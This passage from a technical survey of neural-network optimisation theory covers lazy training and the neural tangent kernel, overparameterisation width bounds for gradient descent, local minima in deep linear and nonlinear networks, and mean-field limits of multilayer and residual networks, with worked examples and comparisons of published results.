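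Linear activation allows an explicit convergence rate, although its risk is not displacement convex. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, studied wide linear networks whose neurons move during training. They assume a smooth loss that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant κ, which means that the squared norm of its gradient with respect to the predictions is at least 2κ times the gap between the loss and its minimum. If the initial weights have covariance σ² times the identity, the loss converges to its minimum exponentially, at a rate of at least 4σ²κ. They also prove that this rate is stable for networks with finitely many neurons.

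The one-example case shows where the rate comes from. Let A be the average of aᵢ² and W the average of wᵢ², and let e = 1 − f be the error. Under gradient flow, with the neurons' speed scaled up by m as in the previous section, aᵢ changes at rate 2ewᵢ and wᵢ at rate 2eaᵢ. A and W then both change at rate 4ef, and f changes at rate 2e(A + W), so AW − f² stays constant. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², this constant is σ⁴. AW is therefore always at least σ⁴, and A + W is at least 2σ². The error then shrinks at a rate of at least 4σ², and the risk e² at a rate of at least 8σ², which equals 4σ²κ because κ = 2 for this loss. With σ = 1, the risk falls by a factor of a million within 1.8 units of time.

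For a single neuron, AW = f² at all times, so A + W has no positive lower bound, and training can stay near the saddle point at the origin for an arbitrarily long time.

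## Why does training reach zero error when the weights barely move?

A very wide network can fit the training data without any neuron moving far, because thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. This happens when the output of a network of width m is scaled by 1/√m instead of the 1/m of the mean-field limit. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, October 2018) uses this effect to prove claim (c), that gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum, for the empirical risk of two-layer ReLU networks. The labels can be arbitrary, but the width must exceed a high power of the number of examples n.

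### An equation for the training errors

The network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ·max(wᵢ·x, 0).

Each wᵢ starts as a standard Gaussian vector. Each aᵢ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Every input has length one. Gradient flow minimises ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², which is n/2 times the empirical risk L̂ and so has the same minima.

Let u be the vector of the n predictions. Under gradient flow, neuron i moves at the rate

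dwᵢ/dt = −Σₗ (uₗ − yₗ)·∂uₗ/∂wᵢ.

By the chain rule, prediction j changes at the rate Σᵢ (∂uⱼ/∂wᵢ)·(dwᵢ/dt). Substituting the first formula into the second gives

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y), with Hⱼₗ = Σᵢ (∂uⱼ/∂wᵢ)·(∂uₗ/∂wᵢ).

For this network Hⱼₗ is xⱼ·xₗ times the share of neurons that are active on both examples. The matrix H is the derivative matrix from the second section multiplied by its own transpose, so its smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when that matrix has rank n, the condition under which a zero gradient implies zero error. The size of the eigenvalue also gives a speed. If it never falls below some λ > 0, then

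d/dt ‖u − y‖² = −2(u − y)ᵀH(u − y) ≤ −2λ‖u − y‖²,

so the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt).

### Why the eigenvalue stays positive

At a random start, H approaches a fixed matrix H∞ as the width grows. The entry of H∞ for two inputs at an angle θ is cos θ·(π − θ)/(2π), so the diagonal entries are ½. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. With only two inputs, λ₀ is 0.5 if they are at right angles but 0.011 if they are 3.6 degrees apart.

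The rest of the proof shows that training cannot destroy this property.

1. If m is at least of order (n²/λ₀²)·log(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of H at the start is at least ¾λ₀, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. H changes only when a neuron switches between active and inactive on some example. A neuron that moves by at most R can switch on example x only if |w·x| was below R at the start, which has probability at most 0.8R. If R is a small constant times δλ₀/n², so few neurons can switch that the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
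3. While it does, ‖u − y‖ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). A neuron's speed is at most √(n/m)·‖u − y‖, so over all of training it travels at most 2√n·‖u(0) − y‖/(√m·λ₀). (The published lemma omits the factor 2, which does not affect the theorem.)
4. Suppose this distance is less than R. Until some neuron has travelled R, step 2 keeps the eigenvalue above λ₀/2, and step 3 then keeps every neuron's distance below R. So no neuron ever travels that far.

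The starting error ‖u(0) − y‖ is at most of order √(n/δ) with high probability, so the distance in step 3 is below R when m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). The theorem states that at this width, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The same width suffices for gradient descent with a step size η of at most a constant times λ₀/n², and each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. If training also changes the output weights, the required width for gradient flow grows only by a logarithmic factor.

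With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.1 and λ₀ at its maximum of ½, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²² neurons before multiplying by the unspecified constant. Du and colleagues expected sharper probability bounds to reduce this number. In their experiments, with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions and random labels, wider networks converged faster, and their neurons moved less and switched on and off less often.

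### The neural tangent kernel

Four months earlier, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had found the same structure in infinitely wide networks of any depth. For two inputs x and x′, they define the kernel

K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)·(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ),

where the sum runs over all the weights. On pairs of training examples K is the matrix H, but it is also defined for new inputs, so it determines the network's predictions on them. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K at a random start converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that K stays constant up to any fixed training time.

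Neither paper's result is a special case of the other. The kernel theorem assumes a smooth activation, infinite width and a finite training time, whereas Du and colleagues' result covers ReLU, which is not smooth, at finite width and over unlimited training time, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

When H is constant, the equation for the errors has an exact solution, in which the component of the error along each eigenvector of H decays independently at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. For the two inputs 3.6 degrees apart, the eigenvalues of H∞ are 0.989 for the average of the two errors and 0.011 for their difference. Reducing the average a hundredfold takes about 5 units of time, while reducing the difference as much takes 420. If the two labels are equal and the network starts at zero output, the slow component is zero.

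Guarantees based on the smallest eigenvalue assume that all of the error shrinks at the slowest rate. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, plotted such a guarantee for a five-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 images. The guaranteed curve was almost flat, while the actual loss fell quickly. They found that real labels have very small components along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, because similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Their bound uses all the eigenvalues and closely follows the measured loss.

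### How far the width has come down

Step 2 gives a loose bound because it adds up the changes in all n² entries of H and applies Markov's inequality to the total. *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019) uses sharper probability bounds, which let each neuron move about n times further before the eigenvalue bound fails. Since the distance travelled falls as 1/√m, this lowers the required width from order n⁶ to order n⁴. Under extra conditions on the data, the paper lowers it to n² times factors that depend on the inputs.

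The later improvements mostly assume random inputs, for which λ₀ stays above a positive constant. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) proves convergence to a nearby global minimum for smooth activations once the square root of the number of weights exceeds n. Its result for the ReLU needs a width of order n⁴/d³. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks* (Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022) trains both layers of a ReLU network with stochastic gradient descent and needs a width of order n^1.25. It also lists results for smooth activations that need a width of only order n.

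Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, proved convergence at a width of order max(n, (n/d)⁴) for ReLU networks with both layers trained. This width is smaller than n^1.25 only when d exceeds about n^0.69. The table compares these bounds for 10,000 examples with 1,000 inputs each, ignoring constants, logarithms, λ₀ and δ.

| Result for the ReLU | Inputs | Width | Width for n = 10,000 and d = 1,000 |
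|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | No two parallel | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | λ₀ > 0 | n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Random | n⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | Random | n^1.25 | 10⁵ |
| Razborov | Random | max(n, (n/d)⁴) | 10⁴ |

A network cannot fit arbitrary labels if it has far fewer weights than examples, so the width has to be at least of order n/d, or about ten neurons here. Song and Yang listed reaching a width of order n, and then of order n/d, as open problems. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent succeeds almost down to a width of order n/d.

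Other losses and special data allow much narrower networks. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that a width polynomial in log n is enough for the logistic loss, which rewards correct classification rather than an exact fit, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025).

In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) show that for the squared loss, 4·log(n/ε) neurons are enough for gradient flow to reach zero empirical risk with probability 1 − ε. Their result uses the 1/m scaling and holds whether the starting weights are large or small. The neurons may move far and H may change a lot. When the inputs are almost orthogonal, the smallest eigenvalue of H stays positive as long as every example keeps at least one active neuron with a non-zero output weight. A random neuron is active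 on a given example, with an output weight of the same sign as the label, with probability ¼. All n examples therefore have such a neuron at the start with probability at least 1 − n(¾)ᵐ, so the number of neurons needed grows only with log(n/ε). The proof then shows that every example keeps such a neuron throughout training.

With 100 examples and ε = 0.01, this means 37 neurons. However, the condition on the inputs is severe, because random inputs are uncorrelated enough only if their dimension d is at least a constant times n², and in that many dimensions a linear model can already fit any labels. Each output weight must also start at least as large in absolute value as the length of its neuron's input weight vector. Dana and colleagues call it an important question whether a dimension of order n would be enough.

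### How far does one neuron move?

A single training example, a unit vector x with label 1, shows the difference between the 1/√m and 1/m scalings. The network's output is c·Σᵢ aᵢ·max(wᵢ·x, 0), where c is the scaling, each aᵢ is fixed at ±1, and the wᵢ are initially standard Gaussian. The neurons start in pairs with equal wᵢ and opposite aᵢ, so the initial output is zero.

Half of the neurons are active on x. Gradient flow moves all of them along x at the same speed, the positive ones forwards and the negative ones backwards, and a negative neuron stops when it reaches zero. After each positive neuron has moved a distance s, the output is

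c·(m/4)·(s + E[min(|G|, s)]),

where G is a standard normal variable and m is large. Training ends when this equals 1. For small s both terms in the bracket are close to s, so s ≈ 2/(cm). With c = 1/√m that is 2/√m, which shrinks as the network widens. With c = 1/m the width cancels, and solving the equation exactly gives s ≈ 3.2. The starting value of wᵢ·x is typically about 1, so this is a large move.

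| Width m | Distance moved, 1/√m scaling | Active neurons that switch off | Distance moved, 1/m scaling | Active neurons that switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 8% | 3.2 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.8% | 3.2 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.08% | 3.2 | 50% |

With the 1/m scaling, nearly every active negative neuron switches off, however wide the network is, so H cannot stay close to its starting value.

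Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call it lazy training when a model trains almost exactly like its linear approximation at the starting point. They showed that the cause is the scale of the output, and that width produces lazy training only through that scale. To correct its starting error, a model has to move its weights by roughly the error divided by the slope of the output. Over that distance the slope changes by the curvature times the distance. The relative change in the slope is therefore about

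κ = error × curvature / slope²,

and training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies both the slope and the curvature by α. If the starting error stays bounded, for instance because the starting output is zero, κ then falls like 1/α. Almost any smooth model can train lazily in this way, including a narrow one.

For a two-layer network with random, centred neurons and a factor c in front of the sum, the average κ is at most a constant times 1/√m + 1/(cm). With c = 1/√m, this bound goes to zero as the width m grows. With c = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and training remains non-linear in the mean-field limit. The size of the starting weights has a similar effect. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in both layers quadruples the output and makes training lazier.

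### What this proves about the landscape

The condition on every neuron in step 2 holds for all weights within a distance R of the start. The squared length of the gradient there is (u − y)ᵀH(u − y), which is at least (λ₀/2)‖u − y‖², so this region contains no spurious critical point where the loss is differentiable. It also contains a global minimum. Almost every random start of a wide enough network has such a region around it. Each neuron moves by at most a constant divided by √m, so the distance the full weight vector moves has a bound that does not depend on m, while the starting point lies about √(md) from the origin.

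The theorem doesn't cover the rest of weight space, where spurious minima do exist. One is the best affine fit to the three training examples in the second section. At this minimum, every neuron is active on all three inputs and H has a zero eigenvalue. If a neuron's weight and bias are standard Gaussian, it is active on all three inputs with probability ¼, so ten neurons all start that way about once in a million draws. A randomly initialized wide network is therefore very unlikely to start near such a minimum.

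A different random start can still lead to a bad fit on the same data. On Boursier and Flammarion's three examples from the previous section, gradient flow from tiny weights ends at the best affine fit at any width. With the bias treated as an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, no two of these inputs are parallel. The theorem of Du and colleagues therefore applies, with different constants, and a wide enough network trained from the theorem's starting weights fits the three labels exactly.

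The guarantee also does not carry over to the population risk. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a finite network cannot match every function near its starting output, so the eigenvalue has no positive lower bound. Chizat and colleagues proved that for smooth models with zero starting output, under a mild condition on the derivatives, lazy gradient flow on the population risk converges to a local minimum, which in general is not global. They saw this in an experiment with 50 student neurons, a three-neuron teacher and 100 inputs. Stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples reached a low population risk from small starting weights but stopped at a higher one from large weights.

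### Do such networks learn anything?

A common objection to the theory is that lazy networks do not learn features. The derivatives ∂f(x)/∂θₚ act as the network's features, and in lazy training they stay as the random start made them. Training only decides how to combine them. If the starting output is zero, the trained network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼK(x, xⱼ),

a weighted sum of n functions that the starting point and the training inputs determine. The labels affect only the coefficients cⱼ.

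This form limits what lazy networks can learn. Suppose the inputs are random strings of d signs, ±1, and the label is the product of two unknown coordinates. There are N = d(d − 1)/2 possible products, all uncorrelated with one another. A lazy network trained on n examples learns a function in a space of dimension n, and this space is the same whichever product is the label. The fractions of variance that the space captures, summed over all N products, total at most n, so on average it captures at most n/N of a product's variance. With d = 100, N is 4,950, so a lazy network trained on 1,000 examples leaves at least about 80% of the variance unexplained on average, whatever its width.

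Networks whose neurons move can learn this task from fewer examples. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that stochastic gradient descent on both layers of a ReLU network learns such a product from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a fixed kernel needs on the order of d².

Experiments by Chizat and colleagues support this. They trained a 50-neuron student network on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled by a three-neuron teacher. The test error rose as they increased the starting weights, up to the level of the linearised model. When they widened the network, the test error stayed near zero with the 1/m scaling but was high with 1/√m.

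They also trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 data set. A wide VGG-11 convolutional network classified 89.7% of the test images correctly after standard training and 61.7% in its linearised form. For a ResNet, another convolutional design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of this gap comes from poor optimisation, since the linearised networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images correctly. The smallest eigenvalues are so small that training barely progresses in some directions. Another group's linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, classified 77.4% of the test images correctly, still well below standard training.

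Razborov grants that the criticism is not "entirely unfounded" but replies that, for regression, evidence of convergence outside the lazy regime was "fragmentary or empirical at best". He treats lazy training as a toy case for developing tools that could handle harder ones. Proofs outside the regime have since appeared, though for special data. Dana and colleagues assume nearly orthogonal inputs, and *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a network with only two ReLU neurons learns a noise-free linear target from a finite Gaussian sample. For arbitrary labels and inputs assumed only to be non-parallel, the proofs that gradient descent fits the data still rely on the weights barely moving.

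## How much of this holds for deeper networks?

Depth alone does not create spurious local minima, since under mild conditions every local minimum of a network with a linear activation is global at any depth. Any non-linearity in the activation creates them. For wide non-linear networks, claim (b) holds if one suitable layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and claim (c) holds when the weights barely change during training. Claim (d) already fails with two hidden layers. The convergence proofs that don't rely on claim (d) cover networks with two hidden layers, deeper networks with specially chosen starting weights, and very deep residual networks.

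### Linear networks of any depth

A deep linear network multiplies its input by p weight matrices, f(x) = Wₚ⋯W₂W₁x. It can only compute linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights. The product loss from the first section is the smallest example.

In 1989 Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum of the empirical squared loss is global for linear networks with one hidden layer, and conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for any depth and widths. Let X and Y be the matrices whose columns are the training inputs and labels. The theorem requires that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the matrix ŶŶᵀ has distinct eigenvalues, where Ŷ contains the predictions of the best linear fit.

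Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, assumed only that X and Y have full row rank. Let r be the smallest width in the network, counting the input and the output. The product R = Wₚ⋯W₁ can be any matrix of rank at most r, so the network's lowest loss equals the minimum of ‖RX − Y‖² over all such matrices. The proof connects the local minima of the two problems.

1. If all weight matrices but one stay fixed, the loss is convex in the remaining one. Lu and Kawaguchi use this to show that near every local minimum there is another with the same loss at which R has rank exactly r.
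2. At such a point, small changes to the weights can produce every small change to R that keeps its rank at most r. So R is a local minimum of the rank-constrained problem, with the same loss.
3. The rank-constrained problem has no spurious local minima.

Step 2 can fail when R has lower rank. For example, if W₁ is the number 0 and W₂ is the vector (1, 0), then R = (0, 0). Changing R to (0, ε) requires turning W₂ by 90 degrees, however small ε > 0 is.

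*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) puts no conditions on the data and allows any convex differentiable loss. Its theorem requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, which always holds for networks with one output. This width requirement removes the rank constraint, and the proof for two weight matrices is short. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to R = W₂W₁, and let the hidden layer be at least as wide as the input.

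1. At a local minimum, W₂ᵀG = 0 and GW₁ᵀ = 0. If the columns of W₁ are linearly independent, the second equation gives G = 0.
2. Otherwise some non-zero vector u satisfies uᵀW₁ = 0. Adding a small multiple of buᵀ to W₂, for any vector b, leaves R unchanged, so the new point is also a local minimum.
3. The equation W₂ᵀG = 0 therefore holds before and after the change. Subtracting one from the other gives bᵀG = 0 for every b, so G = 0. Since the loss is convex in R, the point is a global minimum.

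The loss has to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht's counterexample is, up to a constant, the loss |R₁| + max(1 − R₂, 0), which is zero at R = (0, 1). At W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0) the loss is 1. If W₁ changes to a small number c and W₂ also changes slightly, the first term rises by about |c|, while the second can fall by at most |c| times the size of W₂'s second coordinate, which is still close to zero, so the point is a spurious local minimum.

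Claim (a) thus holds for deep linear networks. Laurent and von Brecht's proof makes no assumptions about the data, so it covers the population risk as well as the empirical risk. For claim (b), Sun and colleagues cite Freeman and Bruna's proof that the set of points with loss below any given level is connected. The result requires some spare width, which the product loss lacks.

### Flatter saddles

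Kawaguchi also found that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle, but with two or more hidden layers, it has none at some saddles.

The smallest example is the loss (1 − xyz)² at the origin. Every second derivative is zero there, because the lowest-order term that depends on the weights, −2xyz, is cubic. Gradient flow takes about 500 units of time to bring all three weights from 0.001 to 0.5, compared with about 3 units for both weights in the loss (1 − vw)².

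Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start avoids saddles with negative curvature, but their theorem does not cover other saddles. In this example, a random start still avoids the origin, since gradient flow converges to it only if |x| = |y| = |z| and xyz is negative. But claim (a) does not imply claim (c) for deep linear networks in general, and Kawaguchi left open how to handle saddles without negative curvature efficiently.

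Kawaguchi extended the theorem to deep ReLU networks under the strong assumption that each path through the network switches on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. The expected output is then that of a linear network. But in a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are on.

### A slight bend in the activation

*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows how fragile the linear result is. Its first theorem covers the empirical squared loss of two-layer networks with biases, where the activation has different slopes on positive and negative inputs, as the ReLU and leaky ReLU do. If the training inputs are distinct, no affine function fits the labels exactly and the width is at least 2, the loss has infinitely many spurious local minima, with the same value as the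 best affine fit.

Such a minimum can arise when every neuron is in the same linear piece on every example, as the second section described. Yun and colleagues proved that it is spurious even when the network is too narrow to fit the data, by showing that a point with lower loss exists.

The proof sorts the examples by their least-squares predictions and splits them into a lower and an upper group so that the errors in the lower group do not sum to zero. Two neurons can then raise the predictions of one group and lower those of the other by the same small amount. This changes the risk to first order, so either this shift or its reverse lowers the risk. A separate argument covers data sets with no such split.

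Suppose the activation σ has slope 1.01 for positive inputs and 1 for negative inputs, and the data are the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 0 and 1. The best affine fit is 1/3 + x/2, with a risk of 1/18 ≈ 0.056. This fit is the global minimum in a linear network. With σ it is still a local minimum, but a₁σ(x) + a₂σ(−x), with a₁ ≈ 50.25 and a₂ ≈ 49.75, fits the labels exactly. If the slopes are 1 + ε and 1, the output weights of this exact fit grow like 1/(2ε) as ε shrinks to 0, while the gap in risk stays at 1/18.

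Their second theorem covers smooth activations, including the sigmoid and tanh, but only for one data set and a network with two neurons. The data are the three examples from the second section, which lie on a line in the plane and have labels 0, 1 and 0. The network can fit them exactly, but it also has a local minimum with risk 2/9.

Ding and colleagues constructed spurious minima for networks of any depth, and *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2020) finds infinitely many at any depth for every piecewise linear activation except the linear one. Claim (a) therefore fails for deep non-linear networks in general.

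### One wide layer

If the last hidden layer of a deep network has at least n neurons, the rank argument from the second section applies to it unchanged, because the earlier layers only supply that layer's inputs. *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* extends the argument to a wide layer anywhere in the network. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs of one layer's neurons, with one row per example.

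1. Suppose the outputs of the wide layer, together with a constant column for the bias, have rank n. If the gradient with respect to the next layer's weights and biases is zero, then D is zero for that next layer.
2. Backpropagation computes D for one layer by multiplying D for the following layer by the transposed weights between them, and then multiplying each entry by σ′. For a strictly increasing activation such as the sigmoid, σ′ is never zero.
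3. So if the weight matrix between the two layers has linearly independent columns, D = 0 in one layer implies D = 0 in the following one. Repeating this up to the output shows that all the errors are zero.

The columns can be linearly independent only if no layer after the wide one is wider than the layer before it. The theorem therefore assumes a network that narrows towards the output, a shape Nguyen and Hein call a pyramid. Their later paper, *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017), proves a similar result for a class of convolutional networks.

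Both papers leave out a set of exceptional points, where spurious minima do exist, as the second section described. Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that in extremely wide networks whose layers narrow after the wide one, every spurious local minimum lies in a non-attracting region, meaning that some path leads out of it without the loss ever increasing.

Two other papers proved results about the whole landscape rather than "almost every critical point". Li and colleagues proved that there are no bad basins, and Quynh Nguyen's *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proved that there are no bad valleys. Nguyen's definition of a valley also covers losses that approach their lowest value without reaching it. All the results in the table concern the empirical risk of fully connected networks with distinct training inputs and a convex loss.

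| Result | Activation | Width condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any continuous | Last hidden layer at least n | No bad basins |
| Li and colleagues | Continuous, and monotone after the wide layer | Any one layer at least n, no widening after it | No bad basins |
| Quynh Nguyen | Leaky ReLU and similar | One hidden layer at least n, narrowing after it | No bad valleys |
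| Quynh Nguyen | Leaky ReLU and similar | First hidden layer at least 2n, narrowing after it | The points below every level form one connected set |

Li and colleagues also assume that some input coordinate takes a different value on every example. Their result covers the ReLU because a bad basin is surrounded by points where the loss is higher by at least some fixed positive amount. Replacing the ReLU with a very close smooth activation changes the loss only slightly on a bounded region, so the smooth network would have a bad basin too. Smooth networks of this width have no bad basins, so neither do ReLU networks. The same reasoning does not work for unbounded valleys. Nguyen's valley results exclude the ReLU because they need a strictly monotone activation that takes every real value.

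Nguyen's proof starts with the case of linearly independent inputs, which needs no wide layer. If the layers narrow and their weight matrices have full rank, the first layer's weights can produce any outputs, whatever the later weights are. Take two weight settings with losses below some level. The later weights of one can move to match those of the other while the first layer's weights change to keep the outputs fixed. Both networks' outputs can then move in a straight line to the same lower-loss target, and the loss never rises above the level because it is convex in the outputs. For arbitrary inputs, the proof uses the wide layer in place of the independent inputs.

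The matching step works because the full-rank matrices of a given shape form a connected set unless they are square. The product loss violates this condition because its weights are 1 × 1 matrices. The full-rank ones are the non-zero numbers, which form two disconnected sets, the positive and the negative numbers.

Connected sets are also consistent with an experiment that Sun and colleagues describe. Garipov and colleagues trained a 164-layer residual network on the CIFAR-100 images from different random starts. On a plane through three of the solutions, the loss was high between any two of them, but it was nearly constant along a simple curve with one trained control point that connected two solutions.

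Li and colleagues consider one layer of width n close to practice, since ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and VGG's widest layer has about 3 million neurons. But VGG is convolutional, and their theorem covers only fully connected networks.

### Training from a random start

The previous section's equation for the training errors, du/dt = −H(u − y), holds at any depth if H sums over all the weights in the network. Each layer adds a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above a positive constant if the smallest eigenvalue of any one layer's matrix does.

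Two papers from November 2018 proved that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero empirical risk in deep networks if every hidden layer is wide enough. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, covered ReLU networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, by Du, Lee, Li and colleagues, covered smooth activations. The width required in the second paper grows exponentially with depth for fully connected networks, but only polynomially for residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input.

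Li and colleagues object that the required widths are far larger than those used in practice, with some results needing on the order of n¹⁰ neurons in each layer. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020), by Nguyen and Mondelli, requires only one wide layer, placed right after the input. The layers after it form a pyramid, and their widths do not depend on n. The wide layer needs on the order of n neurons, or n² with a common random initialization.

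These theorems establish claim (c) for the empirical risk. Those in the November 2018 papers hold in the lazy training regime, so the limits on what lazy networks learn apply to them.

### Residual networks and linear predictors

Instead of proving that all local minima are global, one can ask how bad they are. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, studied networks of the form

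f(x) = v·(x + Vg(x)),

where g is a non-linear network of any depth, and v and V contain trainable weights. For any convex differentiable loss and any data, no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor u·x. The result covers both the empirical and the population risk.

1. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. At a critical point with v ≠ 0, the zero gradient in V gives E[e·g(x)] = 0.
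2. The zero gradient in v gives E[e·(x + Vg(x))] = 0. With step 1, this leaves E[e·x] = 0.
3. Because the loss is convex, any linear predictor's loss is at least the network's loss plus E[e·(u·x − f(x))]. By the first two steps this last term is zero.

If v = 0 and E[e·g(x)] is not zero, changing v and V together lowers the loss, so the point is not a local minimum. If E[e·g(x)] is zero, steps 2 and 3 apply as before.

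The bound cannot be improved in general. If g is a ReLU network whose neurons output zero on every training example, even after small changes to the weights, then f(x) = v·x on those examples for all nearby weights. The best linear fit is then a local minimum of the empirical risk, usually a spurious one. So Shamir's theorem does not establish claim (a), though it does rule out the worst kind of local minimum found in ordinary ReLU networks, where every neuron outputs zero and the network outputs a constant.

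### Why the mean-field argument does not extend

With two hidden layers of widths m₁ and m₂, a mean-field network averages in both layers:

f(x) = (1/m₂) Σⱼ aⱼσ(zⱼ), with zⱼ = (1/m₁) Σᵢ Wⱼᵢσ(wᵢ·x).

*Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Phan-Minh Nguyen, 2019) explains why the two-layer derivation does not carry over directly to deeper networks. In a two-layer network, neurons interact only through the network's output. In a deeper network, all neurons in the second hidden layer take input from the same first-layer neurons, and each neuron's update depends on the adjacent layers. A second-layer neuron also has one incoming weight for each first-layer neuron, so the dimension of its weight vector grows as the first layer widens.

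Nguyen solves this by describing each second-layer neuron with a function that assigns a weight to every possible first-layer neuron. The first layer then corresponds to a distribution ρ₁, and the second to a distribution ρ₂ over pairs of such a function and an output weight. Only the average incoming weight from each type of first-layer neuron affects the result, because random differences between individual weights cancel in the sum.

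The risk is convex in ρ₂ for fixed ρ₁, but generally not in the pair (ρ₁, ρ₂). With a linear activation, one example x = y = 1, and every weight between the hidden layers equal to 1, the output is the average of the aⱼ times the average of the wᵢ. The risk is therefore the product loss in these two averages, which is not convex, so claim (d) fails.

Nguyen's derivation is not rigorous, as the paper states, but experiments support it. Four-layer networks with 100 to 1,600 neurons in each hidden layer learned to classify the MNIST digits, and the performance curves of the wider networks nearly coincided throughout training. The limit describes how training proceeds but does not show that training ends at a global minimum.

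Neurons can also become identical. If the weights Wⱼᵢ start as independent draws from one distribution, then by the law of large numbers, every zⱼ has nearly the same value, with differences of order 1/√m₁, or about 1% for 10,000 neurons. With two hidden layers, different output weights aⱼ still make the neurons develop differently. With three hidden layers, the signals that reach the middle layer from above are also averages, so all its neurons receive nearly the same inputs and updates. In the infinite-width limit, the whole layer acts as one neuron.

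Nguyen and Pham (2020) proved in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* that independent starting weights cause this kind of degeneracy in networks with at least three hidden layers. They also proved global convergence at any depth for specially correlated starting weights.

### Global convergence with two hidden layers

*Global Convergence of Three-layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime* (Pham and Nguyen, 2021) proved convergence without relying on convexity. The network has three layers of weights, and so two hidden layers. The argument uses e(x), the average error of the network at input x.

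1. The first-layer weights start out covering their whole space. Training moves them continuously, so they still cover it at every finite time, as in the proof of Chizat and Bach.
2. If training converges, the derivative with respect to the weights between the hidden layers goes to zero. For a second-layer neuron with output weight a and input z(x), this means that E[e(x)·aσ′(z(x))·σ(w·x)] = 0 for every w.
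3. If the functions σ(w·x) are rich enough to approximate any function of x, then e(x)·aσ′(z(x)) must be zero for almost every x.
4. If σ′ is never zero, as for the sigmoid, and some output weight is not zero, then e(x) = 0 and the network is a global minimum.

The theorem establishes claim (c) for the population risk in the infinite-width limit. Like Chizat and Bach's theorem, it assumes that training converges, here in a strong sense, and does not give a training time. Step 4 does not apply to the ReLU, because the ReLU's derivative is zero on negative inputs.

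### Very deep residual networks

Residual networks avoid some of these difficulties, because each layer changes its input only slightly. A network with L layers and M neurons in each computes

zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + (1/(LM)) Σⱼ h(zₗ; θₗⱼ),

starting from z₀ = x. The final output is x plus an average over all LM neurons, much like a two-layer network of width LM, except that the neurons in layer l receive zₗ instead of x. As L grows, zₗ follows a differential equation along the depth of the network.

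This structure preserves information both forward and backward through the network. Solutions of the differential equation that start at different inputs never meet, so the inputs remain distinct at every layer. The derivative of the loss with respect to zₗ follows a linear equation along the depth, so if it is zero at one layer, it is zero at every layer, including the output.

If no neuron added to a given layer could lower the loss, the derivative of the loss at that layer is uncorrelated with every function the neurons can represent. If the neurons can approximate any function, the derivative must be zero, and the output error must be zero too.

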